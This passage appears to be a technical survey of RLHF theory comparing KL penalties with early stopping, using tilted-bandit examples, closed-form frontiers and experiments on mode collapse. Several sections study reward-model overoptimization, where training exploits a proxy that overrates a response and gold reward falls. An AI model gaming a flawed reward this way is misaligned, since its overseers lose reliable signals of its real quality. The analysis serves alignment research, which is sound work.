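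Both laws would be exact at every time if the rewards of the reference policy's responses were normally distributed. Tilting shifts a normal distribution without changing its variance $\sigma^2$, so the gain is $\sigma^2\lambda$ and the KL divergence is $\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$. This requires that there always be rarer responses with higher rewards. In a real run the reward variance changes, so the KL curve can depart from a quadratic even if the run stays on the path.

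### The path as the reward–KL frontier

No policy with the same KL divergence has a higher expected reward than the policy on the path. The proof takes one line. At $\beta=1/\lambda$, the path policy $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique maximizer of expected reward minus $\beta$ times KL, so any other policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})<\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

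If the two KL divergences are equal, the penalties cancel and $\pi$ has the lower reward. If $\pi$ has a smaller KL divergence, its reward is lower still. The path is therefore the reward–KL frontier, the curve of the highest expected reward available at each KL divergence.

In the example, the path policy at tilt 1 has an expected reward of 1.064. At the same KL divergence, moving probability only from A to C gives an expected reward of 1.051, and moving it only from A to B gives 0.858.

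Dymetman proves the converse, that each path policy has the smallest KL divergence among all policies with the same expected reward. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) fix a KL budget and also obtain the tilted policy, with the tilt chosen so that the policy's KL divergence equals the budget. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that for small budgets the best possible gain is $\sqrt{2V\cdot\mathrm{KL}}$ plus an error proportional to the budget.

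The slope of the frontier has a simple meaning. Dividing the growth rate of reward by that of KL gives

$$\frac{d\,\text{reward}}{d\,\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r)}=\frac1\lambda=\beta.$$

The effective KL coefficient is the rate at which reward increases with KL divergence along the path. It is 10 units of reward per unit of KL at tilt 0.1 and 0.2 at tilt 5. In a run without a penalty, this rate falls steadily, so stopping at time $\lambda$ excludes the part of the path where the rate is below $1/\lambda$.

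### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a program can check the answer, the reward is often 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Tilting multiplies the weight of every correct response by $e^\lambda$ and leaves the others alone. If the reference policy succeeds with probability $p_0$, the success probability $p$ on the path satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\lambda.$$

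The log-odds of success rise linearly with training time. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. This requires a tilt of $\log 81\approx4.39$, which corresponds to an effective KL coefficient of $1/4.39\approx0.23$. With $\eta=0.1$, training takes about 44 steps, and the final policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is 1.76.

The success rate $p$ grows at a rate equal to the reward variance, $p(1-p)$, so it follows an S-shaped curve. One unit of training time takes a policy from 50% to 73%, but from 1% to only 2.7%. Training on a hard task should therefore start slowly, even with exact gradients.

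Dymetman uses these formulas to argue that the KL coefficient is hard to interpret. A target of 90% success needs $\beta=0.23$ if the reference policy's success rate $p_0$ is 10%, and $\beta=0.45$ if it is 50%. Dymetman suggests choosing the target success rate and calculating $\beta$ from it, which requires an estimate of $p_0$. On the exact path, early stopping is simpler because a developer can monitor the success rate and stop when it reaches the target.

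As training continues, the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on success, which gives each correct response $y$ probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/p_0$. In one of Dymetman's examples, three correct responses have reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two incorrect ones have 0.25 each. In the limit, the correct responses have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The ratios between these probabilities stay constant along the path, as they do for any responses with equal reward.

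A policy that always repeats the same correct response also scores 1, and ordinary policy gradient can collapse onto such a policy. Müller and Cayci's result implies that the tilting path instead approaches whichever always-correct policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy.

### Choosing a stopping time when the proxy is wrong

So far we have treated the reward as the real goal. Now suppose that A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 but gold rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model correctly scores B above A, but it scores C far too high. The expected gold reward is then the probability of B.

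The covariance formula gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\pi_\lambda(\mathrm{B})=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(\text{gold},\text{proxy})=\pi_\lambda(\mathrm{B})\,\bigl(1-\mu(\lambda)\bigr).$$

Gold reward rises until the expected proxy reward reaches 1, which is B's proxy reward, and then falls. At the turning point, A and C are equally likely, so $0.6=0.1\,e^{2\lambda}$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12\log6\approx0.896$.

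| Tilt strength | Effective KL coefficient | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.760 | 0.362 |
| 0.896 | 1.12 | 1.000 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.587 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.846 | 0.128 |

With $\eta=0.1$, the best unpenalized run has nine steps. Training to convergence with $\beta=1.12$ gives nearly the same policy, as does maximizing proxy reward under a KL budget of 0.236. A run with $\beta=0.5$ would have to stop after about twelve steps, because that coefficient is too small to keep the policy from moving past the peak in gold reward. The peak is fairly flat, and eight or ten unpenalized steps still give a gold reward of 0.379. By tilt 1.79, gold reward has fallen back to its pre-training value of 0.300, and a longer run reduces it further.

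Several papers analyse this tradeoff in closed form. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same covariance identity to show that proxy reward can rise while true value stalls or declines. Khalaf and colleagues identify the best tilt as the point where gold and proxy reward have zero covariance. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give KL and gold reward as functions of $\lambda$ for a bandit with a learned proxy, although their printed formula for gold reward has an extra factor of $\lambda$.

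*Steered Not Stirred* (2026) compares tilting by the proxy with tilting by the gold reward. For a small tilt $\lambda$, the KL divergence between the two policies is about $\lambda^2/2$ times the variance of the proxy's error. In the example, this divergence is $0.18\lambda^2$, while the gold gain is initially about $0.15\lambda$. For a short run, the benefit grows in proportion to the run's length and the distortion grows with the square of its length, which helps explain why a little training on a poor proxy can still be worthwhile.

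### Why the proxy reward does not show where to stop

Keep the reference policy and the proxy rewards fixed, and change only C's gold reward.

| Gold reward of C | Best tilt strength | Matching KL coefficient | Gold reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | infinite | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.896 | 1.12 | 0.380 |
| 0.5 | 1.792 | 0.56 | 0.600 |
| 1 | no finite best | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

The policies, proxy rewards and KL divergences during training are identical in all four cases, so a developer who sees only those curves cannot tell whether to train at all or to train forever. The best stopping point also depends on the reference policy. With the original gold rewards but equal starting probabilities, A and C are already equally likely, so any training lowers gold reward.

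The best stopping point is finite only if, among the reference policy's responses, the average gold reward at a given proxy reward falls somewhere as proxy reward increases. If this average never falls, the covariance between the two rewards is never negative, and gold reward never declines along the path. Random errors in the proxy that leave the averages in the right order may slow progress, but they don't make overtraining harmful. The harm comes from responses like C, which have a high proxy reward but a low average gold reward.

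Gold reward can have more than one turning point on such a path, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded gold reward. For example, four responses could have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gold rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1. Expected gold reward then starts at 0.301, peaks at 0.386 near tilt 0.94, falls to 0.255 near tilt 2.81, and rises towards 1. There is a single peak if the average gold reward at a given proxy reward rises and then falls once as proxy reward increases. Without that condition, the best policy may still be further along the path when gold reward first declines.

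HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses gold scores to find the peak. It takes a batch of responses scored by both rewards and solves for the parameter at which further optimization stops increasing gold reward. The gold scores might come from a larger reward model that takes too much compute to use throughout. HedgeTune tunes methods that select among sampled responses, but the same idea applies to the path. Each path policy reweights reference responses by $e^{\lambda r}$, so one batch scored by both rewards gives an estimate of gold reward at every stopping time before training begins. The estimate becomes unreliable at large tilts, where a few responses have most of the weight.

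Without gold scores, a stopping point can still be chosen by assuming a limit on the proxy's error. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study small sequential decision problems and derive a stopping rule that provably avoids a decline in true reward. The rule requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and true reward functions, viewed as vectors, and it can stop too soon, missing further gains in true reward. True reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments, so most had no such decline to avoid and early stopping could only forgo gains.

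The amount of preference data also gives some guidance, because it limits how accurate the proxy reward can be. In an extreme example from Zhu and colleagues, the best of three responses has true reward 1 and the others 0. The data compare the best response with the second a thousand times and with the third only once. With probability 0.27 that single comparison favours the third response, and a reward model fitted without limits then rates it infinitely above the best one. Stopping the policy early does not help here, because any positive tilt moves all the probability to the third response. The policy's stopping time can help only if the reward model has bounded outputs or its own training is stopped early.

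For less extreme cases, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, bound the possible gold gain. They assume independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, every policy satisfies

$$\text{gold gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More KL divergence stops helping once $K$ passes the logarithmic term, so they recommend a KL budget that grows like $\log(pM)$. If the proxy's variance stays constant and KL grows quadratically, the matching training time grows like the square root of that logarithm. With $p$ close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would justify a run only about 1.4 times as long.

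Experiments on the dependence on $M$ used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. One version reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by the exponential of the proxy reward, which approximates path policies without a training run. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the best gold gain closely, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.991. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ fitted about equally well. These fits concern the height of the gold-reward peak, not the tilt at which it occurs, so they support the recommended KL budget only indirectly.

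## The case that a KL penalty and early stopping lead to different policies

In the exact bandit, varying the strength of a KL penalty gives the same set of policies as varying the stopping time. Some researchers still expect the two methods to produce different language models, and others think neither controls the right thing. They disagree partly about how real optimizers behave and partly about what the penalty is for.

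### A target that does not depend on the optimizer

The KL-regularized optimum depends only on the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues argue that this separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a trained model behaves badly, either the target doesn't match what people want or training has not come close enough to the target, and these two problems have different remedies.

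We can also approximate the target without reinforcement learning, by filtering samples from the reference policy. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, we could keep every C, keep B with probability $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ and keep A with probability $e^{-2}\approx0.135$. About 29% of the samples would remain, and A, B and C would appear among them with the same probabilities as under the optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which aims to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents, proves that the penalized problem is equivalent to Bayesian inference for an agent's whole trajectory. If nobody can change an agent's weights, there is no training to stop early, but the agent still has a KL-regularized optimum for every $\beta$.

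A stopped run has no such definition. Unless the optimizer follows a known path, "stop after 1,000 steps" specifies a policy only if the step size, batch size and other settings of the run are also given.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence under it, then rescales. Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-regularized optimum as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood. At $\beta=1$, the likelihoods of A, B and C are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The objective divided by $\beta$ is the evidence lower bound, and maximizing it is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

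The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests making the reward the logarithm of a person's estimate that a response has some property. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by that estimate, which is ordinary conditioning on the property. At $\beta=0.5$, it multiplies by the square of the estimate, as if the response had passed two independent checks. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the update treats the evidence as certain.

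The Bayesian reading favours a penalty over early stopping only if the optimizer leaves the tilting path. Natural gradient in the bandit stays on this path, because each step multiplies the current probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$, which is a Bayesian update on a small part of the evidence. Ten steps of size 0.1 make the same total update as a penalty with $\beta=1$.

Bai and colleagues observed in 2022 that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view does not explain this. Reward also rises this way along the tilting path in short runs, but this is weak evidence that real training follows the path, because a small step in almost any direction that increases reward gives a gain proportional to the step's length and a KL divergence proportional to its square.

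### Continued training and useless drift

A penalized run has a resting point, so continuing it for too long does little harm once it has converged. With an adaptive coefficient, the penalty can also reverse an overshoot. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes the controller in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which aimed at a chosen KL divergence:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t),\qquad e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Bigl(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Bigr).$$

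When the divergence is too high, $\beta$ grows by up to 2% per update and pulls the policy back. A developer who relies on early stopping can return to an earlier checkpoint, but doing so also discards whatever the model has learned since.

A penalty also gradually removes changes that don't increase reward. Suppose a bandit has two responses, D and E, with equal rewards and equal reference probabilities, and a few unlucky batches have made D four times as likely as E. The policy now has a KL divergence of 0.193 from the reference but no higher expected reward. Exact natural gradient without a penalty leaves the odds at 4 to 1 for the rest of the run. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies the log-odds by 0.95, so the odds fall to 1.64 to 1 after twenty steps and 1.11 to 1 after fifty. If the developer stops at a chosen KL divergence, this kind of drift counts toward that limit.

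Korbak's forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* gives an example of such drift. A model trained without a penalty received a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for all other text. It lost most of its variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible, although repeated mentions did not increase the reward. On the tilting path, the relative odds of any two texts that mention Paris would have stayed the same. The optimizer must therefore have left the path, so the length of the run alone cannot explain the collapse.

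In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert makes the stronger claim that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, though training may need more steps to reach that divergence. This is false in the exact bandit, because all runs that start from the reference policy and reach the same KL divergence produce the same policy. It could be true of a language model if the penalty removes drift that earns no proxy reward and also lowers gold reward. The book gives no specific experiment for the claim, and the best-known experiment on the question does not support it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not raise gold reward.

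Recent practice does not settle the matter either. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K3 and other language models trained without a KL penalty to a reference policy. The developers of TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, and they set $\beta$ to zero. Stopping a run earlier might have the same two effects.

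A commenter on Korbak's post, whom another commenter identifies as Jacob Hilton, doubts that the penalty is necessary for a different reason. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update moves the policy from the one that generated the current samples, and the commenter argues that, with suitable settings, this limit makes the penalty to the reference policy unnecessary. But the limit controls only how fast the policy moves. As with reference resets in the bandit, small moves can add up to a large one, so without the penalty, limiting the total change still requires limiting the number of steps.

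### Equal gold reward from different policies

*Conditioning Predictive Models* takes an intermediate position. It asks whether RLHF turns a language model into a version of the original conditioned on some observation (the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis") or into an agent that pursues reward. Equal gold reward doesn't settle the question, because the two possibilities differ in how the model behaves in new situations. The paper points out that penalized runs in Gao and colleagues' experiments reached higher proxy reward, which implies that they learned a different policy.

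That inference is sound because expected proxy reward depends only on the policy. The tilting path has the highest expected proxy reward at each KL divergence, so a run with less proxy reward than another at the same KL divergence cannot be on the path. Unless the gap is measurement error, the unpenalized runs must have left the path, and the penalized runs may have too.

The three-response example shows that different policies can have the same gold reward. The proxy rewards of A, B and C are again 0, 1 and 2, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

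| Policy | A | B | C | KL | Expected gold reward | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| First trained policy | 0.540 | 0.400 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Second trained policy | 0.486 | 0.400 | 0.114 | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Both trained policies improve on the reference policy by both measures, and they would be at the same point on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence. They differ in how often they give A and C, which have the same gold reward.

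A reader raised this possibility in the comments on *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao's forum post about the paper. The reader also argued that the agreement in gold reward should break down as the proxy reward model grows and trains on more data. An accurate proxy is close to the gold reward, so a method that gains more proxy reward for the same KL divergence should also gain more gold reward.

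An author of the paper replied with no firm explanation, but guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that these extra steps have some unusual effect. They might exploit the proxy's errors further, in which case the penalty's advantage in proxy reward would disappear once reward models became good enough. So the reader expects better reward models to produce a gain in gold reward, while the author suspects they would remove the gain in proxy reward. In the exact bandit, extra steps have no such effect.

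Another exchange under the post was about the strength of the evidence for equivalence. The authors had found that the gold-reward curves overlapped, so stopping alone could reach the same combinations of gold reward and KL divergence as a penalty could. They were less confident in this finding than in their others because it was sensitive to the training settings. A reader asked for the KL divergence between an early-stopped model and a penalized one, which would have directly measured how different the policies were, but the authors did not have that figure to hand.

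Despite the difference in proxy reward, *Conditioning Predictive Models* sees little practical difference between a KL penalty and early stopping. The paper doubts that early stopping converges to the Bayesian posterior, but it treats such limiting results as only a rough guide to real training. The bandit proof shows that early stopping can reach the exact posterior, so this doubt applies to particular optimizers and not to early stopping in general. The paper also describes models that, after reinforcement learning, settle on one successful kind of response and neglect others that are equally good. The posterior would keep the reference policy's odds between those responses, so a penalty in the objective does not guarantee a model close to the optimum.

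### Flat and sharp optima

Ackermann and colleagues object to controlling distance at all, because the reward model can be much more accurate on one policy's responses than on another's even when both policies have the same KL divergence. They would rather steer training towards policies whose responses the reward model scores accurately, and they argue that these tend to be at flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely reduce the proxy reward.

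Their proof uses a simplified setting in which a response is a point in continuous space and the policy adds normally distributed noise $Z$ to an average response. Suppose that parameter changes up to a certain size reduce expected proxy reward by at most $\hat L$, and that these changes can move the average response by a distance $D$ in any direction. Suppose also that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. The slope at the average response is then at most

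$$G=\frac{\hat L}{D}+\frac{\kappa D}{2}+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

A flatter optimum has a smaller $\hat L$ or a larger $D$, and the bound tightens as $\hat L$ falls.

We call two responses a sharp pair if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. If $K/\delta>G$, at least one response in any sharp pair must lie farther than $(K/\delta-G)/\kappa$ from the average response. The probability of drawing a sharp pair is then at most twice the probability that the noise exceeds this distance.

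The last step shows that sharp pairs make the reward model inaccurate. Assume that the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the true rewards of two responses in a sharp pair differ by at most $L\delta$. If this is less than $K$, the reward model predicts a stronger preference than people have. Measure its error by the extra Bradley–Terry loss, the average log-probability it loses compared with the true reward when predicting people's choices. If $P$ is the probability of a sharp pair, then

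$$\text{extra loss}\ \ge\ 2\,\bigl(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2P.$$

For example, the extra loss is at least 0.013 if the proxy gap exceeds 2, the true gap is at most 0.5, and 10% of pairs are sharp.

This argument shows that sharp pairs imply errors, but a flat optimum can have errors too. A reward model can overrate a whole region smoothly, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then lead training to a flat but wrong optimum. The three-response example illustrates this danger, although the theorem doesn't cover it because the example has no distance between responses. Between the start and tilt 5, the length of the gradient with respect to the logits falls from 0.367 to 0.028, while expected gold reward falls from 0.300 to 0.020.

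Applying the argument to language models also requires a distance between texts under which similar texts deserve similar rewards. For a math problem with one correct answer, changing a digit can change the true reward completely. Ackermann and colleagues therefore rely on experiments for language models. In one, training with reference resets achieved higher gold reward than training with a weaker penalty that has the same theoretical optimum.

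If they are right, early stopping has a disadvantage that cannot appear in the bandit. They find that the gradient becomes much smaller only after the reward has stopped rising, so a run that ends earlier never reaches this phase. On their account, extra steps can make the reward model more accurate on the policy's responses, whereas the author in the forum exchange suspected that extra steps exploit the reward model's errors.

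### Where the views part

The kind of gradient matters because language-model developers mostly use variants of ordinary policy gradient. In the exact bandit, ordinary and natural policy gradient reach the same optimum when there is a KL penalty, but we can't infer from this which policies ordinary policy gradient passes through when there is no penalty. The further those policies are from the tilting path, the less well a stopping time can replace a KL coefficient.

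A language model also generates its responses token by token. Adding the reward to the log-probability of a whole response requires coordinated changes to many next-token probabilities, and an update that treats each token separately may not produce them.

The probabilities of all responses come from shared parameters, and developers estimate each gradient from a limited sample of responses. Either can cause training to shift probability between responses for reasons unrelated to their rewards. A penalty can correct this drift, so if the drift is large, stopped and penalized runs can differ considerably at the same KL divergence.

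Whether equal gold reward is enough depends on what a developer wants. One commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* values the penalty mainly because it keeps the model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. A well-timed stop might serve the second purpose equally well. Another commenter considers it very important that the trained model be a conditioned version of the original. Early stopping serves that purpose only if it gives a policy close to the penalized one, which equal gold reward does not ensure. In the table above, both trained policies score 0.40, but one gives the overrated response C almost twice as often as the other.

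## Does ordinary policy gradient follow the same path?

Even with one prompt and exact gradients, ordinary policy gradient usually leaves the tilting path, so stopping it early usually gives a policy that is not the KL-regularized optimum for any KL coefficient. With a KL penalty, ordinary gradient ascent still converges to the KL-regularized optimum, but this can take an extremely long time.

### The two flows

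Let the step size shrink towards zero, so that training becomes a smooth flow in the training time $t$. Natural gradient then changes each logit at the rate $r(y)$, up to a shared constant, so the log-odds of two responses $a$ and $b$ obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=r_a-r_b.$$

Under ordinary gradient, the rate for each logit is $\pi_y A_y$, where $A_y$ is the response's advantage, and the log-odds obey

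$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=\pi_a A_a-\pi_b A_b,$$

a formula that Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make the basis of their analysis.

If the reference policy gives each of $n$ responses probability $1/n$, the ordinary rate at the start is $(r_a-r_b)/n$, so the ordinary flow starts in the same direction as the natural one but moves $n$ times slower. The two paths generally separate once the probabilities become unequal. One exception is a uniform reference policy with right-or-wrong rewards. The correct responses then stay equally probable with each other, as do the incorrect ones, and ordinary gradient follows the tilting path exactly, but more slowly. The paths also coincide when there are only two responses, because the policy can then move only along a single line.

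When the reference policy is not uniform, the two flows differ from the start. In the running example, ordinary gradient at first pushes B and C equally, so the odds of C against B do not change, while natural gradient raises the log of those odds at rate 1.

For two responses $a$ and $b$ with equal rewards, ordinary policy gradient changes $\log(\pi_a/\pi_b)$ at the rate $A(\pi_a-\pi_b)$, where $A$ is their shared advantage. If $A$ is positive, the more likely response becomes even more likely relative to the other, so probability concentrates among good responses. If $A$ is negative, the ratio moves toward one, and probability evens out among bad responses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studies a small bandit with two equally rewarded responses and also attributes the concentration to each response's update being scaled by its current probability.

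### Two correct responses

Keep the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but let B and C both be correct, so that the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. On the tilting path B stays three times as likely as C for ever. Under ordinary gradient, their logits change at rates proportional to $\pi_B$ and $\pi_C$, which means that

$$e^{-\theta_C}-e^{-\theta_B}$$

never changes. If the logits start at the logarithms of the reference probabilities, this constant is $10-10/3=20/3$, and the odds of B against C are $1+\tfrac{20}{3}e^{\theta_B}$. As the success rate approaches 1, $\theta_B$ grows without limit, and so do the odds.

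| Success rate | Time, natural | Probability of C, natural | Time, ordinary | Probability of C, ordinary | Odds of B to C, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.113 | 3.4 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 0.175 | 3.1 | 0.125 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 2.60 | 0.225 | 8.6 | 0.100 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 5.00 | 0.248 | 59 | 0.040 | 24 |
| 99.9% | 7.31 | 0.250 | 520 | 0.013 | 74 |

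Under ordinary policy gradient, C gains a little probability while A still has plenty to lose, then loses probability to B, although C is just as good as B. The two methods give similar policies at a 50% success rate but very different ones at 99%, where the ordinary policy has a KL divergence of 1.02 from the reference policy, compared with 0.86 for the path policy.

No stopping time fixes this, because every KL-regularized optimum keeps the odds of B to C at 3 to 1, and ordinary policy gradient moves the policy away from those odds as soon as training starts.

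The collapse is slow, however. Late in training the odds grow roughly as $3.3\sqrt t$, so doubling them takes a run four times as long. Growth slows because the advantage of a correct response shrinks to zero as the success rate rises, which Sinha and colleagues overlook when they describe the divergence as exponential. Natural gradient on the same objective keeps the odds at 3 to 1, which contradicts their claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimization algorithm. Their theorem covers ordinary gradient on softmax logits.

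### Losing the best response

Ordinary policy gradient can also make the best response less likely for a while. This never happens on the tilting path, where every response with above-average reward gains probability.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.4, the policy first moves towards the second-best response and needs more than 7,000 steps to escape. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps. On the tilting path from the original starting probabilities, the best response overtakes the second-best at time $\log 5/0.1\approx16$, which is about 40 steps of the same size.

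Mei and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the gap between expected reward and its maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ and no faster. The table is consistent with this. Reducing the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about 460 units of time under ordinary policy gradient and 2.3 on the tilting path.

### Experiments on collapse, and two remedies

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested the collapse in a bandit small enough to observe every probability. The bandit has 20 outputs, three of them correct, and the policy is a softmax with one logit per output. They trained the policy for 300 steps without a KL penalty, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from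 its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The probabilities of the three correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, 1.5:1.2:1 or 1:1:1, with five random seeds each. In both unequal cases, the output that started with the highest probability also ended with the highest in all five runs. Lochab and colleagues measured diversity by the entropy of the distribution among correct outputs, as a share of its maximum. This entropy ended at about 16% for the 4:2:1 start and 32% for the 1.5:1.2:1 start. On the tilting path it would have stayed at its initial values, 87% and 99%. So in this bandit GRPO moves far from the path, in the direction the exact flow predicts.

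Every run from the equal start also collapsed, three onto one output and one onto each of the other two. Exact gradients would have kept the three outputs equally likely, so this collapse comes from sampling, which the formula for the flow leaves out.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not explain the collapse. With one prompt and exact gradients, it scales every logit's rate of change by the same factor, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed.

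Expected reward is the same for all policies that always answer correctly, so Lochab and colleagues propose UCPO, which adds a penalty that favours spreading probability equally among correct responses. They tested it on three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, and Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer.

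| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which cancels the factor $\pi_y$ in the update. The logits then change at the rate $r_y-\pi_y\sum_{y'}r_{y'}$ and stop changing when probabilities are proportional to rewards. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers. Every run included a KL penalty to the pretrained model. The share of valid answers that the trained model produced rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in three-dimensional reconstruction and from 10% to 61% in Boolean problems.

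Both remedies prevent collapse by changing the target of training. In the example with two correct responses, each remedy would make B and C equally likely, whereas the KL-regularized optimum keeps them at 3 to 1. Equal probabilities may suit a developer who wants many different solutions. But neither remedy returns training to the tilting path, so a stopping time still has no matching KL coefficient.

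### With a penalty, both gradients reach the same optimum

Now add a KL penalty with a positive coefficient. Let $\ell(y)$ be the log-ratio of response $y$, and let $g(y)=r(y)-\beta\,\ell(y)$ be its reward after the penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent changes each logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi_y\,\bigl(g(y)-\bar g\bigr),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ under the current policy. Every probability is positive, so the flow can rest only where $g$ is the same for all responses. There the log-ratio is $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, which makes the policy the KL-regularized optimum.

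To see that the flow does reach this point, let $\zeta$ be the vector $g$ minus its unweighted mean. It measures how far the policy is from the optimum, and it obeys

$$\frac{d\zeta}{dt}=-\beta\,\zeta\ \text{ (natural)},\qquad \frac{d\zeta}{dt}=-\beta F\zeta\ \text{ (ordinary)}.$$

The Fisher matrix $F$ changes how fast the components of $\zeta$ shrink, but all of them eventually shrink to zero. The length of $\zeta$ decays at rate $\beta$ under natural gradient, and at a rate of at least $\beta$ times the smallest response probability under ordinary gradient.

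In the example with two correct responses and $\beta=0.5$, the optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.169, 0.623 and 0.208. Natural gradient keeps the odds of B to C at 3 to 1 throughout. Ordinary gradient first raises them to about 4.2 to 1, near time 7. The penalty then lowers them to 3.4 to 1 at time 20 and 3.1 to 1 at time 40. So both gradients lead to the same final policy, but they give different policies at any earlier stopping time.

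With only two responses, the two flows differ by a single positive factor. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies such a case, with one logit $v$ per prompt, starting at $v_0$, and a reward margin $m$. The logit changes at the rate $\sigma'(v)\,[m-\beta(v-v_0)]$. Since $\sigma'(v)$ is always positive, the logit settles at $v_0+m/\beta$.

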